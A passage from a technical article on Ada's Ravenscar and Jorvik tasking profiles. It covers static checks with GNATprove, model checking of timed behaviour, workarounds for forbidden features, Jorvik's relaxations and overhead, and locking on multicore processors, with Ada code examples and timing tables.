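| Two tasks waiting at one entry or suspension object | Only one task in the whole program ever calls it | Flow analysis |
| Ceiling violation | Priorities are constant, and the text identifies the object in each call | Flow analysis to find the calls, then a proof for each |
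| Waiting inside a protected object | Nothing that the object calls may contain a waiting operation | Flow analysis |
| A task that ends | The end of the task's code is unreachable, and no exception can occur | Flow analysis for the end, proof for the exceptions |
| Use of data before initialisation | Sequential elaboration, and initial values for all shared data | GNATprove requires both |

The ceiling check would catch the fault in the tank's shutdown procedure, where the stop task, at priority 20, calls `Latest`, whose ceiling is 15. GNATprove finds the call even if it is several procedures deep, and tries to prove that 20 is no greater than 15. This is false, so the proof fails before anybody runs the program.

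Most of these checks are conservative and can reject safe code. Suppose a procedure `Report` has a parameter that controls whether it waits for the disk, and a protected procedure calls it with waiting turned off. No task ever waits inside the protected object, but GNATprove still flags the call because it classifies each procedure as a whole. Under the one-caller rule, it also flags two tasks that call the same entry, even if they do so in different operating modes and never at the same time.

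Naydich and Guaspari note in *Timing analysis by model checking* that whether a program ever has two tasks waiting at one entry is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer for every program. A tool that never misses a violation must therefore reject some correct programs. Burns and colleagues mention model checking as a less restrictive alternative that requires more extensive analysis.

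A compiler alone cannot guarantee that a task never ends. The stop task cannot end if GNATprove proves that no exception can occur in it and that its loop has no exit. The proof must cover every index, division and range check in the code that the task calls, so it takes much more work than enabling the profile.

#### Starting in the right order

In Ada, elaboration is the phase in which a program initialises its packages. By default, a task starts before the initialisation code in its own package body has run. If that code loads the maximum temperature from permanent memory, the heater task might read the limit before it has a proper value.

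Tests can easily miss this fault. Burns and colleagues point out that the outcome may vary with the speed of the hardware, or with whether the build includes run-time checks. The heater might always run second on the development board and first on the delivered one. A programmer can make a task wait at first, but an interrupt handler cannot wait. Neither mistake necessarily raises an exception.

Under `pragma Partition_Elaboration_Policy (Sequential);`, the program finishes all initialisation before it starts the tasks and attaches the interrupt handlers. GNATprove requires this setting to analyse tasks. Initialisation code can set an ordinary variable that a single task uses afterwards, without protection, because the two never run at the same time. Any number of tasks can also read an unprotected variable that nothing changes after initialisation, provided that the programmer marks it as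 constant from then on.

#### Where the checks have gaps

GNATprove checks for conflicts between tasks only among the packages that the current source file uses, directly or indirectly. If a library declares two tasks in unrelated files and both wait on the same suspension object, the tool can miss the error. To avoid this, AdaCore suggests adding a dummy main program that refers to every package in the library.

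GNATprove may also report conflicts that can't happen. It treats any library-level procedure without parameters as a possible main program, so it may report a conflict between a task and a procedure that is never used as one. For each interrupt handler, it also warns that the operating system or the run-time system may already have reserved the interrupt. An engineer has to check this and dismiss the warning by hand.

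### Searching every state

None of these checks can show that events happen in the right order. In the pump and heater program, for example, every variable is properly protected and every entry has one caller, yet both tasks wait for ever. Model checking can find such faults because it searches every reachable state of a model of the program.

For programs that depend on time, the model is usually a set of timed automata. Each automaton is a diagram of states and transitions, plus clocks that all advance at the same rate. A task with a 10 ms period could have a "waiting" state, which it leaves when its clock reaches 10, resetting the clock. If the search finds a forbidden state, the tool prints the sequence of steps that led there, which a failed proof usually does not provide.

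Ravenscar attracted this work early, partly because its run-time system is small enough to model too. *A Formal Model of a Ravenscar-Compliant Run-Time Kernel and Application Code* (Lundqvist and Asplund, 1999) models the basic operations of such a system and uses the model checker UPPAAL to verify a sample application running on it. *A Formal Model of the Ada Ravenscar Tasking Profile; Protected Objects* (Lundqvist, Asplund and Michell, 1999) extends this work to protected objects. In *How to Verify Concurrent Ada Programs*, Burns and Wellings (1999) checked an Ada implementation of atomic actions, a protocol that lets several tasks carry out a joint operation without interference from others. They argued that the tools were mature enough for ordinary engineers.

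#### A spacecraft that must not lose a command

Ober and Halbwachs describe one case more fully in *On the timed automata-based verification of Ravenscar systems*. The program, from Astrium Space Transportation, had two tasks, three protected objects and about 20 procedures, functions and entries. The guidance task reads a position every 8 ms, computes a new one and writes it back. The command task waits for commands from the ground and writes the position they contain. The guidance task must not overwrite a commanded position with a value it computed from an older position.

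Ober and Halbwachs found that stating this requirement exactly took two conditions. The first is that after the command task writes a position, the guidance task's next read must return it. This alone would let the command task delay its write for many cycles, so they also required it to write before the next guidance cycle starts.

The command task also enforces a minimum separation between its responses, as the tank's stop task does. The results depended on that figure:

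| Enforced separation | Shortest gap between commands | Size of the search | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1 ms | Stopped after 30 violations | under 1 s | Second property fails |
| 10 ms | 10 ms | 45,332 states | under 5 s | Both hold |
| 6 ms | 1 ms | 336,487 states | under 46 s | Both hold |

The failure occurs when a second command arrives 1 ms after the first. The task has handled the first command but sleeps until 10 ms have passed, and two guidance cycles may start in the meantime. With a separation of 6 ms, at most one can start. (The published table gives the last gap as 1 s, apparently a misprint, since the text says 1 ms.) Response-time analysis would not find this fault, because both tasks meet their deadlines throughout.

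Ober and Halbwachs kept the search small by discarding every run in which a second command arrived while the first was still waiting, so the results do not show what happens to a command in that situation. They also took each task's longest response time from a separate calculation. An ordinary timed automaton cannot easily represent a task's execution time under preemption, because its clocks cannot stop while another task has the processor.

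#### How fast the search grows

The translated model had 34 components, but most of them only held data or waited, so the number of states depended mainly on the two tasks. More tasks, or less convenient numbers, can enlarge the search quickly. Naydich and Guaspari checked the deadlines of two tasks that share nothing but the processor, and changed only the figures:

| Task A: execution time / period | Task B: execution time / period | States | Time | Time with an earlier method |
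|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 10 | 10 / 30 | 11 | 0.10 s | 0.24 s |
| 29 / 59 | 61 / 181 | 1,002 | 0.10 s | 13.73 s |
| 167 / 353 | 313 / 997 | 5,013 | 0.40 s | 106.95 s |

The reason is probably the time the two periods take to line up again. With periods of 10 and 30, the pattern repeats every 30 time units, but with 353 and 997 it repeats only every 351,941. Naydich and Guaspari warn that the comparison with the earlier method, which used a different and less mature tool, is not strictly scientific. Response-time analysis settles all three cases in a few lines of arithmetic, so model checking is worth the effort only for other questions.

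In one example, three periodic sensor tasks write to a buffer through a single protected entry, which blocks them when the buffer is full. The standard calculation doesn't apply, because each task can stop halfway through its work, and GNATprove would reject the three callers. A model that includes the timing is enough to determine whether two of the tasks can ever wait at the entry together.

### Between the model and the code

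A model checker proves properties of a model, and somebody has to ensure that the program behaves the same way. Burns and colleagues state that the link between model and program can be precise but never formal, because Ada, like other engineering languages, has no complete mathematical definition. They recommend standard task templates, each with a ready-made model, so that engineers reuse a translation that others have already examined.

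Ober and Halbwachs worked out systematic translation rules but had not yet built a compiler to apply them. Their model deliberately allows everything the program can do and more. When two tasks of equal priority are ready, either may run first in the model, whereas the run-time system follows the order of the queue. A proof that something never happens in the model therefore also holds for the program, but a reported violation may be one that the real queue would prevent.

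The gap between a verified model and its implementation is wider in hardware. In *Evaluation of Delay Queues for a Ravenscar Hardware Kernel*, Naeser and Furunäs designed four versions of the queue of tasks that wait for the clock, and verified them in UPPAAL together with sample applications. They then translated the models by hand into VHDL, a language for describing circuits. UPPAAL lets a designer declare that several steps happen as one, or that a step takes no time. VHDL has no equivalent, so they ran the circuit's clock fast enough to finish the steps the model treats as urgent between two ticks of the system clock. The proof applies to the chip only if that timing holds and the translation contains no mistakes.

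Automatic translation would remove the second of these risks if the translator is correct. *A Tool for Automatic Model Extraction of Ada/SPARK Programs* (Silva, Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes work on a program that turns RavenSPARK code into UPPAAL models. In *ADA Software Model Checking* (2021), Krishnamurthy set out to generate models from an industrial machine's Ada code and to trace the results back to the source.

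### Why progress is harder to prove

The properties in GNATprove's list are all safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Liveness properties require that something good eventually happens, for example that the heater task runs again. A tool can often prove a safety property by showing that the program contains no code that could violate it. To prove a liveness property like this one, it has to show that some other task will reach the statement that sends the signal, whatever values the program has computed by then.

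In an example from AdaCore's guide, two tasks take turns in a section of code that only one may enter at a time. Each waits on its own suspension object and, after its turn, sets the other's to true. GNATprove confirms that only one task can wait on each object. But suspension objects start out false, so unless some other code sets one of them, both tasks wait for ever, and mutual exclusion holds only because neither enters the section.

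The same caution applies to AdaCore's report that GNATprove correctly found no possible deadlock in a traffic-light program with two tasks and one protected object. The user's guide defines deadlock as tasks stuck trying to enter locked protected objects. The ceilings prevent this, so the heater and the pump would pass that check.

Models with extra behaviour are also less useful for checking progress. If the model includes a way out of a waiting state that the real program lacks, a check that tasks can always escape that state may pass even though the real program can get stuck there. If the model lets a task postpone its work indefinitely when the real program doesn't, a check that the work always gets done may fail even though the real program always does it.

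A time limit removes much of the difficulty. Burns and colleagues observe that progress in a real-time system has to happen by a known deadline, and a model checker can look for a missed deadline. The spacecraft's second property has this form, since it requires a write before the next guidance cycle rather than just eventually. For the tank, an engineer could add a clock that restarts whenever the heater runs and require that it never exceed 100 ms. The search would then find the circular wait in the first 100 ms of model time.

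## What do the restrictions cost, and what does Jorvik give back?

The main drawback of the restrictions is that programmers have to write more code. Burns and colleagues illustrate how much more by using Ravenscar to reproduce several forbidden features that take only a few lines in full Ada. Jorvik, the newer profile, makes some of these rewrites unnecessary, but it needs a larger run-time system and a more complicated timing calculation.

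### Waiting with a time limit

Suppose the tank's heater task should wait for the pump's signal, but only until a time called `Limit`, after which it raises an alarm. Full Ada has a form of select statement for this, the timed entry call:

```ada
select
   Flow.Wait;
   Timed_Out := False;
or
   delay until Limit;
   Timed_Out := True;
end select;
```

Under Ravenscar there is no select statement, and a task cannot withdraw an entry call. Something else has to open the barrier when the time is up. Burns and colleagues use an extra task. The code below follows their design, with names that suit the tank:

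```ada
protected Flow with Priority => 11 is
   entry Wait (Timed_Out : out Boolean);
   procedure Send;                     -- the pump task calls this
   procedure Too_Late;                 -- the timer task calls this
private
   Open, Late : Boolean := False;
end Flow;

protected body Flow is
   entry Wait (Timed_Out : out Boolean) when Open is
   begin
      Timed_Out := Late;
      Open := False;
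   end Wait;

   procedure Send is
   begin
      Late := False;
      Open := True;
   end Send;

   procedure Too_Late is
   begin
      if Wait'Count = 1 then           -- the heater is still waiting
         Late := True;
         Open := True;
      end if;
   end Too_Late;
end Flow;

task Timer with Priority => 11;

task body Timer is
   Limit : Time;
begin
   loop
      Timer_Control.Wait (Limit);      -- waits until the heater sets a limit
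      delay until Limit;
      Flow.Too_Late;
   end loop;
end Timer;
```

The heater task passes its time limit to the timer task through a second protected object, `Timer_Control`, which is not shown here. In the heater task, the calls `Timer_Control.Set_Time (Limit)` and `Flow.Wait (Timed_Out)` replace the select statement. The published version takes nearly 60 lines, about 15 of which a protected object would need even without the time limit.

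Burns and colleagues describe the result as identical in function to the timed call, but it isn't quite. The heater task below allows 50 ms for each signal:

| Time (ms) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Heater task sets a limit of 50 and calls `Flow.Wait`; timer task sleeps until 50 |
| 10 | Pump task sends its signal, and the heater task carries on |
| 40 | Heater task sets a limit of 90 and calls `Flow.Wait` again; timer task is still asleep |
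| 50 | Timer task wakes, finds the heater task waiting and opens the barrier |

The heater task reports a time-out after 10 ms instead of 50. The timer task then picks up the limit of 90 and may cut the heater's third call short in the same way.

The time limit can also fail to take effect. If busier tasks delay the heater task between its two calls until the limit has passed, the timer task runs first because it has the higher priority. It finds no task waiting and does nothing. The heater task then calls the entry and waits with no limit. Numbering the calls would fix both faults but would need even more code.

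AdaCore's *Task Suspension with a Timeout in Ravenscar/Jorvik* (2021) avoids the extra task by using a timing event. The waiting task sets the event for its deadline and then waits on a suspension object. If the deadline comes first, the event's procedure records a time-out and releases the task. If another task signals first, the signalling procedure cancels the event, so that it can't interrupt the next call, and releases the waiting task without recording a time-out.

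This version does less than a timed entry call. A signal that arrives when no task is waiting has no effect, so the program must send another. An entry can also hand over data in the same indivisible step that releases the caller, whereas here the waiting task learns only that something has happened and must fetch the data separately. The event's procedure runs at the highest interrupt priority, so the timing calculation must include its running time for every task. Programmers outside AdaCore have run into the same limitation, and Entropic Thoughts' *Selective Delays in SPARK and Ravenscar* is one blogger's second article about it.

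### Two tasks at one entry

Burns and colleagues also consider two helper tasks that should start work together when a backlog grows too long. In the tank, the backlog might be log records. When more than 10 are pending, a new record must release both helpers, but only if both are idle. In full Ada, both helpers wait at one entry, here called `Assist`, and the procedure that adds a record checks the length of the queue:

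```ada
procedure Add is
begin
   Pending := Pending + 1;
   Go := Pending > 10 and Assist'Count = 2;    -- both helpers are waiting
end Add;
```

`Go` is the entry's barrier, and the entry's body closes it again when the second helper leaves. Only one task may wait at an entry under Ravenscar, so each helper needs its own protected object, and one object has to ask the other:

```ada
--  in the object where helper B waits
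procedure Add is
begin
   Pending := Pending + 1;
   if Pending > 10 and Assist'Count = 1 then   -- B is waiting
      Helper_A.Try_Release (Go);               -- releases A if A is waiting
   end if;
end Add;

--  in Helper_A, the object where helper A waits
procedure Try_Release (Done : out Boolean) is
begin
   Go := Assist'Count = 1;
   Done := Go;
end Try_Release;
```

If A is busy, `Done` is false and both barriers stay closed. Burns and colleagues point out that the scheme is safe because a Ravenscar task cannot cancel an entry call. In full Ada, which allows time limits on entry calls, a helper might cancel its call after the check.

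Their original grows from about 25 lines to about 40. A third helper would need a third object, and `Add` would have to call through a chain of three objects before any barrier opened. The ceilings must rise along that chain, as for any nested calls.

### A buffer between tasks

A fixed-size buffer is the standard textbook use of a protected object. A task that adds a record has to wait if the buffer is full, and a task that removes one has to wait if it is empty. The buffer therefore needs two entries, but Ravenscar allows only one per protected object.

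Burns and colleagues keep the records in a protected object with two procedures, `Place` and `Extract`, which report whether they succeeded. A task that fails waits on a suspension object, `Non_Full` or `Non_Empty`, and tries once more. This is the published buffer that can lose a record when a flag is left over from earlier. The other end has the same fault, and it takes only three steps to appear. One task adds a record, the logger removes it, and the logger asks for another. `Non_Empty` is still set, so the logger doesn't wait, its second attempt fails, and it carries on with a record that nobody filled in. A loop cures this:

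```ada
procedure Extract_Item (Item : out Reading) is
   OK : Boolean;
begin
   loop
      Buff.Extract (Item, OK);
      exit when OK;
      Suspend_Until_True (Non_Empty);    -- may return at once
   end loop;
   Set_True (Non_Full);
end Extract_Item;
```

The programmer still needs a matching procedure for adding records and the protected object that both procedures call. The published package is about 60 lines long, with comments in place of the code that stores the records. It works for only one producer and one consumer, because only one task can wait on each suspension object. A complete buffer with two entries takes about 30 lines and works for any number of tasks.

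### Tasks that come and go

In place of features that create or change things during a run, Burns and colleagues suggest declaring every variant in advance and leaving the unused ones dormant.

| Forbidden feature | Replacement | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Creating and ending tasks | A pool of tasks declared at start-up, each waiting until another task wakes it | Each task occupies memory for the whole run, and the pool cannot grow |
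| Changing a task's priority | One task for each operating mode, each with its own priority | Several tasks for one job |
| Exchanging interrupt handlers | One handler that branches on the current mode | The timing calculation must allow for the slowest branch |
| Requeue | The entry returns a status, and the caller then calls the next entry | Two steps instead of one, free of races if each entry has one caller |

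Burns and colleagues offer these replacements for programs that do not need timing analysis. A team that needs it would have to count every task in the pool as active, or show separately which tasks can be active at the same time.

None of these replacements stops a task that is already running. In *Stopping and starting tasks in Ravenscar*, a thread on an Ada forum, a programmer wanted to freeze a task and resume it later, and could think only of having the task check a flag periodically. The programmer noted that this does not act immediately and fails if the task gets stuck before reaching the check. Someone replied that Jorvik didn't seem to help, which is correct because Jorvik keeps the bans on `Ada.Asynchronous_Task_Control` and on changing priorities.

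### Where the complexity goes

Pat Rogers, who works on embedded and real-time systems at AdaCore, argues in the company's *An Introduction to Jorvik, the New Tasking Profile in Ada 2022* (2021) that rewrites like these move complexity from the run-time system into the application rather than removing it. Instead of relying on the run-time system's general way of managing a queue, the team builds a chain of protected objects for one purpose and has to analyse it as part of its own program.

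The buffer and the timer support his view. Three of the profile's leading experts published both as teaching examples, and both contain faults that depend on timing. By contrast, every program that uses a vendor's queue helps test it.

On the other hand, every program carries the overhead of what is in the run-time system. AdaCore gives the example of the abort statement, which makes a program larger and slower even if it never aborts anything. A team seeking certification must also produce evidence for the whole run-time system, so one carefully written timer in the application may well take less work than general support for select statements. Rogers accepts this up to a point, but argues that at some stage the extra application code becomes a reason not to use the profile.

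Rogers repeats a maxim from the Ravenscar community and extends it to Jorvik: a program that cannot reasonably be expressed in the profile is not a program for that profile. Burns and colleagues similarly intend their rewrites for an awkward requirement in one part of a program, and warn against using tricks and conventions to bring back full Ada. The maxim sets no threshold, and Rogers concedes that it is hard to say when a program genuinely needs a forbidden feature. It is still useful advice for a project lead, who should reconsider the choice of profile when workarounds begin to accumulate.

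### What Jorvik changes

AdaCore developed the profile in 2016 under the name `GNAT_Extended_Ravenscar`. Ruiz, Gingold and colleagues (2017) presented it at the Ada-Europe conference in Vienna in *A New Profile Based on Ravenscar*, which closed with the hope that the next Ada standard would include it "with a much better name". Ada 2022 included it as Jorvik, and GNAT still accepts the old name as an alias.

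Jorvik has the same three policies as Ravenscar and 20 restrictions instead of 26. *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* lists six that it removes and one that it replaces:

| Ravenscar restriction | Under Jorvik | What the programmer gains |
|---|---|---|
| `Max_Protected_Entries => 1` | Removed | Several entries on one protected object |
| `Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 1` | Removed | Several tasks waiting at one entry |
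| `Simple_Barriers` | Replaced by `Pure_Barriers` | Barriers that compare values |
| `No_Relative_Delay` | Removed | Waiting for a length of time |
| No use of `Ada.Calendar` | Removed | The time of day, for example in log records |
| No use of `Ada.Synchronous_Barriers` | Removed | Objects that hold a group of tasks until the last one arrives |
| `No_Implicit_Heap_Allocations` | Removed | Data whose size the compiler cannot work out in advance |

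Under Jorvik, the helper tasks and the buffer no longer need a rewrite. The timed call and the task pool still need one because Jorvik, like Ravenscar, forbids select statements, dynamic task creation, the rendezvous, abort and requeue.

AdaCore describes the last four relaxations as mostly a matter of convenience. For example, a relative delay can add a pause between switches of an electromechanical relay, which burns out if it switches too often. Preemption can lengthen the pause, but that doesn't harm the relay. A Ravenscar program can get the same effect by waiting until `Clock` plus an interval.

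A relative delay remains a poor way to write a periodic task. AdaCore's coding guideline *Use the Jorvik Profile (CON02)* uses a loop that executes `delay 1.0` and then prints "Ping" as its compliant example. The compiler accepts it, but each round takes one second plus the time the task spends printing or waiting for the processor, so the pings drift.

Without the heap restriction, a compiler can allocate a whole protected object on the heap even though the programmer never wrote `new`. GNAT would do this if, for example, the object contained a text whose maximum length came from a function that runs at start-up, because it could not reserve a fixed space for the object. AdaCore therefore added two restrictions to Jorvik in GNAT, `No_Implicit_Task_Allocations` and `No_Implicit_Protected_Object_Allocations`, so GNAT rejects such a declaration. They are not in the Ada 2022 definition, though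 Rogers wrote in 2021 that AdaCore would argue for them in a later revision. Until a revision adopts them, another vendor's Jorvik compiler may accept code that GNAT refuses.

### Barriers that compare values

With two entries and richer barriers, the buffer becomes the version that most Ada programmers would write first:

```ada
protected body Log_Buffer is
   --  Slots are numbered from 0; First is the oldest record's slot
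   entry Put (Item : Reading) when Used < Places is
   begin
      Slots ((First + Used) mod Places) := Item;
      Used := Used + 1;
   end Put;

   entry Get (Item : out Reading) when Used > 0 is
   begin
      Item := Slots (First);
      First := (First + 1) mod Places;
      Used := Used - 1;
   end Get;
end Log_Buffer;
```

The run-time system tests the actual count after every operation, so no flag can be left over and a waiting task wakes only when it has something to do.

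`Pure_Barriers` limits a barrier to constants, simple values stored in the protected object, the number of callers waiting at one of its entries, comparisons, membership tests, conditional expressions and the logical operators `and`, `or`, `xor` and `not`. Function calls are not allowed, apart from a few that the compiler can evaluate itself. So `when not Is_Full` fails to compile, even if `Is_Full` only compares `Used` with `Places`. Rogers regrets this, because the function's name makes the comparison's meaning clear. The restriction also excludes addition, presumably because a sum can overflow and raise an exception. An array element is allowed only if its index is a constant, because the program would otherwise have to check the index at run time.

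These limits exist because the Ada standard does not specify how often the run-time system evaluates a barrier. Without them, a barrier could call a function that reads a sensor's status register, on hardware that clears the register at each read. A run-time system that tested the barrier once would find the new reading and open the entry, but one that tested it twice might find nothing the second time. A barrier without side effects gives the same result however many times the run-time system evaluates it. The limits also prevent barriers from recursing or from raising exceptions, which would complicate the run-time system.

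Ruiz and colleagues show how far a pure barrier can go with an object that releases a group of tasks together. In this adaptation of their code, `Leaving` is true while a group is on its way out:

```ada
entry Gather when Leaving or Gather'Count = Group_Size is
begin
   Leaving := Gather'Count /= 0;      -- is anyone still queued?
end Gather;
```

With a group size of three, the first two tasks to call `Gather` wait in its queue. When the third joins them, the count reaches 3 and the barrier opens. The run-time system takes the first caller off the queue and runs the body, which sets `Leaving` to true because two callers remain. This keeps the barrier open for the second caller, although the count is now below 3. When the body runs for the third caller, the queue is empty, so the body sets `Leaving` back to false and the barrier closes until the next group has gathered. This entry breaks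 two Ravenscar rules, because several tasks wait at it and its barrier refers to `'Count`.

### Queues have a limit

Jorvik allows queues, but unlike full Ada it bounds their length, because it keeps every rule that fixes the list of tasks. Each task can wait at only one entry at a time, so in a program with nine tasks, a caller can find at most eight others ahead of it, and all the queues together hold at most nine.

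The engineer can often do better than that. Ada 2022 has an aspect, an annotation on a declaration, that sets a maximum for a single entry:

```ada
entry Put (Item : Reading) with Max_Entry_Queue_Length => 2;
```

The 2017 presentation and AdaCore's *Predefined Profiles*, a chapter of the GNAT documentation, call it `Max_Queue_Length`. The run-time system checks the limit at each call and raises `Program_Error` in a task that exceeds it.

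This check matters most when a team moves an existing program from Ravenscar to Jorvik. Any unit that meets Ravenscar's rules also meets Jorvik's, so the team need only change the name in the profile directive. But the change silently removes the check for a second caller. In the earlier example, the warning lamp task shares `Stop_Button.Wait` with the stop task. Ravenscar raises an exception in one of the two tasks, but Jorvik lets both queue. If the lamp task is first when the operator presses the button, it takes the signal and resets `Pressed`, so the lamp lights but the stop task goes on waiting and the tank keeps running. Setting the entry's maximum queue length to 1 restores the exception.

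Under Jorvik, a high-priority task can wait at an entry behind a low-priority one, because the profile prescribes no queuing policy and Ada's default is first come, first served. The programmer can add `pragma Queuing_Policy (Priority_Queuing);` so that the highest-priority task is served first. Under Ravenscar the policy makes no difference, because no queue ever holds more than one task.

### Queues in the timing calculation

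A queue changes how long an operation on a protected object can take. Under Ravenscar, a protected procedure can open at most one barrier for at most one caller. Under Jorvik, the run-time system must test all the object's barriers after each procedure or entry and run one open entry that has a caller. It must repeat this until no open entry has a caller, because each entry body may change the data and open another barrier.

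GNAT has the task already inside the object do this work, which Ruiz and colleagues call "last task in". That task executes the entry bodies for all the callers it has released, so the processor does not have to switch to each of them in turn. In the example with the helper tasks, whichever task adds the eleventh record also runs the body of `Assist` twice, once for each helper.

In the response-time calculation, that work adds to the execution time of the task that makes the call. If that task has a low priority, the work also lengthens the blocking time of higher-priority tasks, because the caller stays at the object's ceiling priority until the work is done.

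Ruiz and colleagues bound the extra time by multiplying the execution time of each of the object's entries by the most callers that entry can have, then adding the results. Suppose a program has nine tasks, and one object has entries A and B, whose bodies take 0.2 ms and 0.1 ms respectively.

| Assumption about callers | Extra time |
|---|---|
| Eight other tasks at each entry | 8 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.1 = 2.4 ms |
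| Eight other tasks in all, each at one entry | 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 ms |
| Declared maximum of 2 at A and 1 at B | 2 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.5 ms |

The first row applies their rule with no declared limits and counts every task twice, which is safe but wasteful. The second row uses the fact that a task can wait at only one entry. On one processor, no task can be served twice in the same round, because the released callers cannot run until the task inside has left. The third row shows that the aspect is worth writing, because it lets the programmer choose a limit that the run-time system enforces.

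AdaCore concludes that schedulability analysis remains possible under Jorvik. Its argument holds for blocking time but establishes less about how long a task spends in the queue, which depends on when another task opens the barrier. A sensor task that finds the buffer full stops halfway through its job, whereas the standard calculation requires a task to wait only at the start of its loop. Naydich and Guaspari used model checking for an example of this kind. An engineer who wants to keep the standard calculation has to show that the buffer never fills, for instance by making it large enough to hold everything the sensors can produce between two runs of the logger.

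### The cost in speed

Ruiz and colleagues measured the overhead that Jorvik's more general run-time system adds to programs that don't use its extra features. They ran the ESA Ravenscar Benchmarks, a set of test programs that obey Ravenscar's rules, on two versions of the run-time library that differed only in the profile they supported.

| Operation | Slowdown under the new profile | Reason |
|---|---|---|
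| Entry call, barrier open | 54% | The run-time system looks for further entries to serve afterwards |
| Entry call, barrier closed | 25% | The caller joins a queue |
| Protected procedure call, object has a closed entry | 13% | The run-time system checks for open entries |
| Reading `'Count` inside a protected procedure | 21% | The run-time system has to work out the number |
| Reading `'Caller` inside an entry body | 58% | The task running the body may not be the one that called |

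Objects without entries are unaffected, because GNAT uses a separate, simpler routine for them. `Latest`, which only stores and returns a reading, would be as fast as before.

Ruiz and colleagues point out that percentages of very short times can mislead, because going from two instructions to three is a 50 per cent increase. They report that the actual times are still small and call the overhead acceptable, but their presentation gives no times in microseconds, and AdaCore was measuring its own product. If an entry call took 2 microseconds under Ravenscar, it would take about 3.1 under the new profile, and a task making one such call every 10 ms would need an extra 0.01 per cent of the processor. For most programs the longer blocking time will matter more than this extra processor time.

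### Which profile for which program

AdaCore's documentation lists four areas that Ravenscar serves: safety-critical systems that need formal certification, high-integrity systems that need formal verification, hard real-time systems, and embedded systems with little memory. AdaCore recommends Jorvik only for hard real-time or low-memory embedded programs that need neither formal certification nor formal verification. It recommends Ravenscar for programs that need certification or must be as small and fast as possible.

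The recommendation is based largely on the run-time system. Jorvik's queues, loops over entries and repeated barrier tests give a certifying authority more code to examine and the vendor more states to cover with evidence. AdaCore extended SPARK to accept Jorvik in 2017, so an engineer can prove the absence of run-time errors in application code under either profile.

Moving a program from Ravenscar to Jorvik is much easier than moving it back. The move to Jorvik takes one changed line and, for safety, a queue limit of 1 on each existing entry. To move back, a team might have to turn every buffer into a protected object with two suspension objects, and check that no flag is ever left over. Similarly, AdaCore's coding guideline rates the effort of bringing non-compliant code into Jorvik as high, because programs that already use features outside the subset can be difficult to convert. A team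 that might later need certification therefore has good reason to start with Ravenscar, even if Jorvik would make the first version easier to write.

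## Do the guarantees hold on multicore processors?

The guarantees hold only partly on multicore processors. If engineers permanently assign each task to a single core, they can still calculate response times core by core. But ceiling locking alone no longer prevents two tasks from using the same protected object at once, so the run-time system needs real locks, and nested locks can deadlock. A task's worst-case execution time also depends on what the other cores are doing, and neither profile limits this interference.

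### Why a raised priority is not enough

While a task is using a protected object, its raised priority keeps out only callers on the same core. Suppose the tank's controller moves to a two-core chip, with the logger on core 1 and the pressure task on core 2, and the run-time system still relies on priorities alone.

| Time (ms) | Core 1 | Core 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Logger enters `Latest`, and its priority rises from 5 to 15 | Idle |
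| 0.1 | Logger copies the pressure | Pressure task becomes ready and starts at once |
| 0.2 | Logger is still inside `Latest` | Pressure task calls `Latest.Put` and stores a new pressure and time |
| 0.3 | Logger copies the time | Pressure task sets the valve |

The logger records a mismatched pair, the race that the protected object was supposed to prevent. A higher ceiling would not help, because the scheduler on core 2 does not use the logger's priority.

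### One core for each task

In Ada, the programmer can fix a task's core next to its priority:

```ada
task Pressure_Control with Priority => 15, CPU => 2;
```

Both profiles forbid the program to change a task's assigned processor at run time. *The Ravenscar and Jorvik Profiles* advises vendors to support a fully partitioned approach, in which each core has its own queue of ready tasks and no task appears in two queues. According to a note in the same clause, "many guarantees of single CPU scheduling no longer apply" when there are several cores.

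Partitioning gives each core a fixed list of tasks with fixed priorities, so single-processor analysis still applies to each core. Pinho (2023), in *Real-Time Parallel Programming*, reports that partitioning is the prevailing approach to hard deadlines on multiprocessors for this reason, although it often wastes capacity. For example, partitioning cannot fit three tasks that each need 60 per cent of a core onto two cores, because one core would have to run two of them. A scheduler that moved tasks between cores could in principle fit all three, since together they need only 180 of the available 200 per cent.

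Timing is harder to predict when the scheduler chooses a core during the run. *A Timing-Anomaly Free Dynamic Scheduling on Heterogeneous Systems* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with seven tasks, two processors and two graphics chips. When every task takes its longest time, the work finishes after 18 time units. When some tasks finish early, the scheduler makes different choices and the work takes 20.5. Simulating every task at its longest time therefore underestimated the worst case in this example. The figures do not transfer to Ada, because these tasks run without preemption and depend on one another.

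*Design and Implementation of a Ravenscar Extension for Multiprocessors* (Chouteau and Ruiz, 2011) described a partitioned run-time system while Ada 2012 was still in preparation. *A Certifiable Approach to Multicore Using Ada* (Ruiz, Ada-Europe 2026) describes how AdaCore's current one works. If the pressure task on core 2 opens a barrier for the logger on core 1, core 2 sends core 1 an interrupt. Core 1 then makes the logger ready itself, so core 2 does not touch core 1's queue.

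### Spinning for a lock

A protected object with callers on several cores needs a lock in shared memory. A task that finds the lock taken spins, testing the lock in a loop and keeping its core busy until the lock is free. Burns and Wellings, in *Locking Policies for Multiprocessor Ada*, cite considerable evidence that spinning works better than suspending the task, unless protected operations are very long.

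In GNAT, each caller takes a numbered ticket, and callers get the lock in that order. Ruiz bounds the wait at (n − 1) times the longest time a task can spend inside the object, where n is the number of cores. With four cores and operations of at most 10 microseconds, a task spins for at most 30 microseconds.

This bound holds only if the task holding the lock keeps running. Suppose the logger is inside `Latest` on core 1, at priority 15, when the operator presses the stop button. The stop task, also on core 1, has priority 20 and preempts the logger for 1 ms. The pressure task on core 2 spins for that millisecond as well as for the logger's own time in the object.

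A team can prevent this by giving every object shared between cores a ceiling above all task priorities, so that no task can interrupt a lock holder or a spinning task. The Multiprocessor Stack Resource Policy (MSRP) of 2001 does this, and the survey *Multiprocessor Real-Time Locking Protocols* (2019) calls it the first spin-lock protocol with a sound analysis. But the stop task must now wait for the logger, and for any callers ahead of the logger on other cores, even though it never uses `Latest`. Burns and Wellings think no protocol is better if every deadline is still met, but they doubt that this one can serve as a general solution.

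Burns and Wellings prefer their own Multiprocessor resource sharing Protocol (MrsP), in which a task waiting for an object spins at the object's ceiling priority, and its core can run the task holding the object if that task is preempted. When the stop task interrupts the logger, the run-time system moves the logger to core 2, one priority level above the spinning pressure task. The logger finishes its operation and returns to core 1, and the pressure task enters the object. The pressure task has waited only for the logger's own work, and the stop task has not waited.

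### The response-time formula for several cores

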